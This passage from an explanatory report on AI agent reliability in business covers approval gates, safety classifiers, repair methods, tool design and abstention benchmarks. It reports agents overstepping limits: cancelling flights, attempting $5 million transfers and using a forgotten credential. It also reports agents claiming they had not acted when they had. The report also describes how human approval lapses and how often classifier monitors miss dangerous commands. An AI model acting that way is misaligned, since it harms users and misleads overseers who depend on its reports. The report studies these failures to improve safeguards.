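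The figure was about two-thirds in an earlier wave of the survey, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, so it rose before it fell. Companies may have become more cautious in August, but three surveys of this kind don't establish a trend.

Of the respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% had seen an agent or a similar feature pass the tests and then fail customers within the past year. Such tests can't replace monitoring agents in use. 26% expected monitoring tools to be the fastest-growing part of their spending on reliability, and 30% expected human review to be.

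Monitoring limits damage only if someone can act on an alert in time. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that 21% of enterprises couldn't stop an agent's spending while it was happening.

### What people do at an approval gate

An approval gate works only if the person reads the request. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's published data, new users turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

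Anthropic concludes that users switch from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users step in at the right moments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of human approval. Users accepted 97% of Claude's requests to act but rejected 39% of its plans. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a bad sign. To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request.

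The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, caught 937 of them, or 89%. These groups follow from the published totals:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Both together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

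The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer working on her company's live system might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product and benefits when customers let agents run for longer. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but users chose their own approval mode and may have been doing different work. The test's weaknesses less easily explain the drop within a session, because they were present from the start.

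Anthropic has since made the classifier the default for most users, but it still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production. That recommendation seems right, because the classifier missed 11% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous.

Companies should probably ask people to approve fewer things. A supervisor could approve a plan instead of fifty separate commands. People reject plans more often than commands, which suggests that they do consider the plans, though some of those rejections will be matters of taste.

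### Repairing failures as they happen

None of these surveys can separate the effect of a workflow from that of the model or the staff, and Project Vend had the same problem. Controlled experiments can isolate the workflow's effect, though most use invented tasks.

An agent whose tool call fails often just tries again. This can help when a server is briefly overloaded, but not when the agent has supplied a badly formatted date. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes software built to monitor each step, identify the type of failure and choose a matching repair. It retries after a timeout, corrects a malformed value, repeats a search whose results are out of date, and passes the case on if it reaches a set limit. It then checks the repaired result.

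The researchers tested this on 100 synthetic tasks in which they planted faults:

| Method | Success | Success with one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Matched repair | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| Start again with a new plan | 93.8% | 88.2% |

With one attempt allowed, the failure rate was 6.0% with matched repair and 14.7% with retrying. The advantage was smaller when the software could try several times, because simple retries then fixed more of the faults. Babu and Agrawal measured cost by counting calls, so their results give little information about money spent or waiting time.

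This is good evidence that the repair should fit the fault, but the size of the effect probably won't carry over to real work. The researchers chose both the faults and the repairs, and the main experiment isolated the recovery software from the behavior of a live model. A company's systems will also fail in ways that nobody anticipated. Some repairs are risky too. If a refund request times out after the bank has received it, a retry could pay the customer twice.

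### Plans that ordinary code carries out

Most agents decide what to do next after every tool result. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) describes a method in which the model instead writes the whole plan at the start, including its assumptions and what to do if a step fails. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks the record of what happened. The model runs again at the end to write the answer, and once before that if the plan needs repair. It therefore runs two or three times per task, however many tools the plan uses.

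Enabe compared this with a step-by-step agent on six benchmarks with four models. The planned version gave more correct answers in 16 of the 24 combinations. Coin flips would produce a result at least this good about 8% of the time, so the count alone is modest evidence that planning is more accurate. Planning did well on tasks that consist of looking things up or divide neatly into parts, while the step-by-step agent was better when the right next step depended on what it had just found.

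A business can also have someone read the plan before the agent acts. If a refund agent writes down "verify identity, open the order, refund 54.04 to the original card", a supervisor can approve all three steps at once. A step-by-step agent can't show its later steps because it hasn't chosen them yet.

### Tools that appear only when the agent needs them

The more tools an agent has, the more ways it can choose wrongly at each step. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives each tool a short contract that lists the information the tool requires and what it produces. For instance, a tool that changes a calendar entry needs the entry's identification number, so the software hides the tool until a search has found that number.

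This reduced the number of visible tools from 100 to one and cut the text the model had to process by about 90%, from 26,172 tokens (the units in which models read text) to 2,528. Writing contracts by hand for hundreds of tools would be a lot of work, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write them from documentation and records of earlier runs. Agents succeeded on 98.0% of 102 synthetic tasks with these contracts and 99.0% with contracts written by people, a difference of one task.

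That comparison shows that a model can write usable contracts, but not how much hiding the tools improved success. With only one tool visible, the agent has almost no choice left, so the contracts in effect become the workflow. If a contract includes a mistaken requirement, the agent may never see the tool it needs.

A company could enforce its rules the same way. For example, a shop could hide its refund tool from the agent until the identity check has succeeded. The software would also have to reject calls to hidden tools, in case the agent tried one.

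### The same model with different tools

Fixed lists of tools make an agent easier to control, but they can make it much less capable. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared such lists with a shell, a text interface through which an agent can run almost any command on a computer. They used two benchmarks. One simulates a software company with shared services and coworkers, and the other is APEX-Agents, with its tasks from banking, consulting and law. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8, with partial credit for unfinished tasks:

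| What the agent could use | Software company | Cost per task | APEX-Agents | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tools | 44.9% | $1.20 | 41.1% | $0.73 |
| Programs that call only the listed tools | 52.9% | $0.64 | 40.1% | $0.61 |
| Fixed list and a shell | 67.2% | $0.55 | 47.2% | $0.60 |
| Shell alone | 69.4% | $0.37 | 48.5% | $0.48 |

With the shell alone, the agent scored higher and cost less on both benchmarks. The share of software-company tasks it finished completely rose from 24.1% to 50.6%. GPT-5.5 also did better with a shell. A shell lets an agent combine several operations in one command instead of calling separate tools one at a time.

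Mak and colleagues had to write the 60 tools for the software company themselves, so a better set might have narrowed the gap. The gap was much smaller on APEX-Agents, where the benchmark supplied the tools.

The scores also don't measure the main benefit of a fixed list of tools, which is that it limits what an agent can reach. An agent with a shell can use any credential it finds on the computer, as the agent at PocketOS did with a forgotten token. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell only where the company can isolate it from everything else, and programs limited to approved tools where security rules require a fixed list. By their figures, a fixed list gives a company more control but a lower success rate.

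The best set of tools also depends on the model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, gave agents 55 tasks on a simulated desktop, such as adding a sound file to a presentation. They changed only how the agent had to express its mouse clicks and typing:

| Model | Separate functions, positions in pixels | One function, positions from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 87.7% | 32.7% |
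| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 28.9% | 81.6% |

A company would choose Kimi if it tested the two models with the first interface, but Qwen if it used the second. Many of Qwen's failures were trivial. In one task, it gave the position of a click as "[780]" when the software required "780". The software prompted it again without identifying the error, and ended the task after Qwen had made the same mistake three times, before it had taken any action. When the researchers returned an error message, models recovered from nearly all such mistakes.

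Zhao and colleagues also ran eight models in 126 setups that varied the interface, the output format and the amount of history the model could see. GPT-6 Astra was the steadiest, scoring between 84% and 94% in most setups, while Claude Fable 5 ranged from 52% to 88%. Replacing the full history with short summaries lowered every model's score by 7 to 24 points.

Other studies also found that no interface is best for every model. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 7.7 points higher when it wrote code than when it called tools directly, but Kimi 2.6 did better with direct calls. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that saving an agent's progress so it could resume after an interruption helped all three model families tested, while the value of a final check varied by model.

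This helps explain why upgrades are difficult. One team in the production study kept running old models because new ones broke its workflows. In an October survey reported in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), 47% of respondents worked at companies that had replaced the model in a live system within the past year. Of these, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. A better model may therefore make a well-adjusted workflow perform worse until someone adjusts it again.

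### Agents that know when to stop

Escalation often depends on the agent recognising that it should not go ahead. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of synthetic tasks. The agent should complete one version of each task, but refuse or ask when given the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a necessary tool being missing or two records disagreeing. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

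The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should not have. They were no more careful when an action would change records than when they only had to write a report. Missing tools were the easiest problem for them to recognise, and conflicting evidence was the hardest.

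When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already given the agent the relevant information. Seven models cancelled a passenger's flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user it had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

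These figures may exaggerate the problem for current agents, because the test predates the newest models and another model generated all the tasks, though human reviewers rated at least 94% of a sample of them as well designed. Newer models from Anthropic and Google had become better at holding back, while the newer GPT-5 models had improved mainly at completing tasks.

Some safeguards don't require better judgment from the agent. A booking system could block a cancellation until the replacement flight is confirmed, and a limit on transfer amounts would stop the $5 million transfer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that by the time an agent decides to stop, it may already have done something irreversible.

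Training a separate model to decide when the agent should stop has had small and mixed results. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each available choice: asking the user, searching for information, making a change that can be undone or making one that can't. They used the outcomes to train a controller to pick which kind of action the agent should take next, leaving the agent itself unchanged.

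On new kinds of task, the controller raised the agents' scores by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for two of the three agents the gain could be due to chance. The controller also increased the number of irreversible actions taken without permission, which a company would want it to prevent. The agents were small Qwen3 models, so stronger ones might respond differently.

The score fell by 0.07 when the controller directed the agent throughout a task, but rose by 0.03 when the controller handed back control after making the same choice three times in a row. Prompting a model to choose among the actions did no better than always making the same choice, and always asking the user was far worse. An agent that escalates everything is also of little use to a company, since its staff would have to do all the work.

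### What fixed workflows miss

A fixed workflow is easier to check because its designers know which steps will run and can test each one. Its weakness is the case they did not foresee. An invented example shows when that weakness matters. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims and can choose between two systems:

| | Handled by staff | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow: handles 850 familiar claims, 98% correctly, and passes on the rest | 150 | 17 |
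| Open-ended agent: handles all 1,000 claims, 90% correctly | 0 | 100 |

The workflow prevents 83 mistakes but leaves staff with 150 claims to handle. It is the better choice if a mistake costs more than about 1.8 times as much as handling a claim by hand (150 / 83). That is almost certainly true of a wrongly refused operation, but it may not be true of a badly worded reminder.

The calculation depends on the workflow recognising unfamiliar claims. If half of the 150 went through the usual steps and came out wrong, the workflow would make 92 mistakes, nearly as many as the open-ended agent. The insurer might also notice them later, because every step would have run as designed. The approval team's random sample of confident answers can help reveal new kinds of case that the workflow treats as routine.

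Designers can add a rule for each new case, but this lengthens the instructions and leaves more to recheck when the model changes. About 12% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey had instructions of more than 10,000 tokens, and the interviews suggest that long instructions grow gradually as teams add restrictions and exceptions.

Companies can fix some steps of a job and leave others to the agent. In Anthropic's shop, the agent had to check prices before each quote for a new product but was free to find suppliers. The software-migration team let its agent explore until changes would reach production. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that Adobe, Salesforce and other early users have moved to fewer, more narrowly targeted agents and are redesigning the work around them. Designers have fewer cases to foresee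 when an agent's job is narrower.
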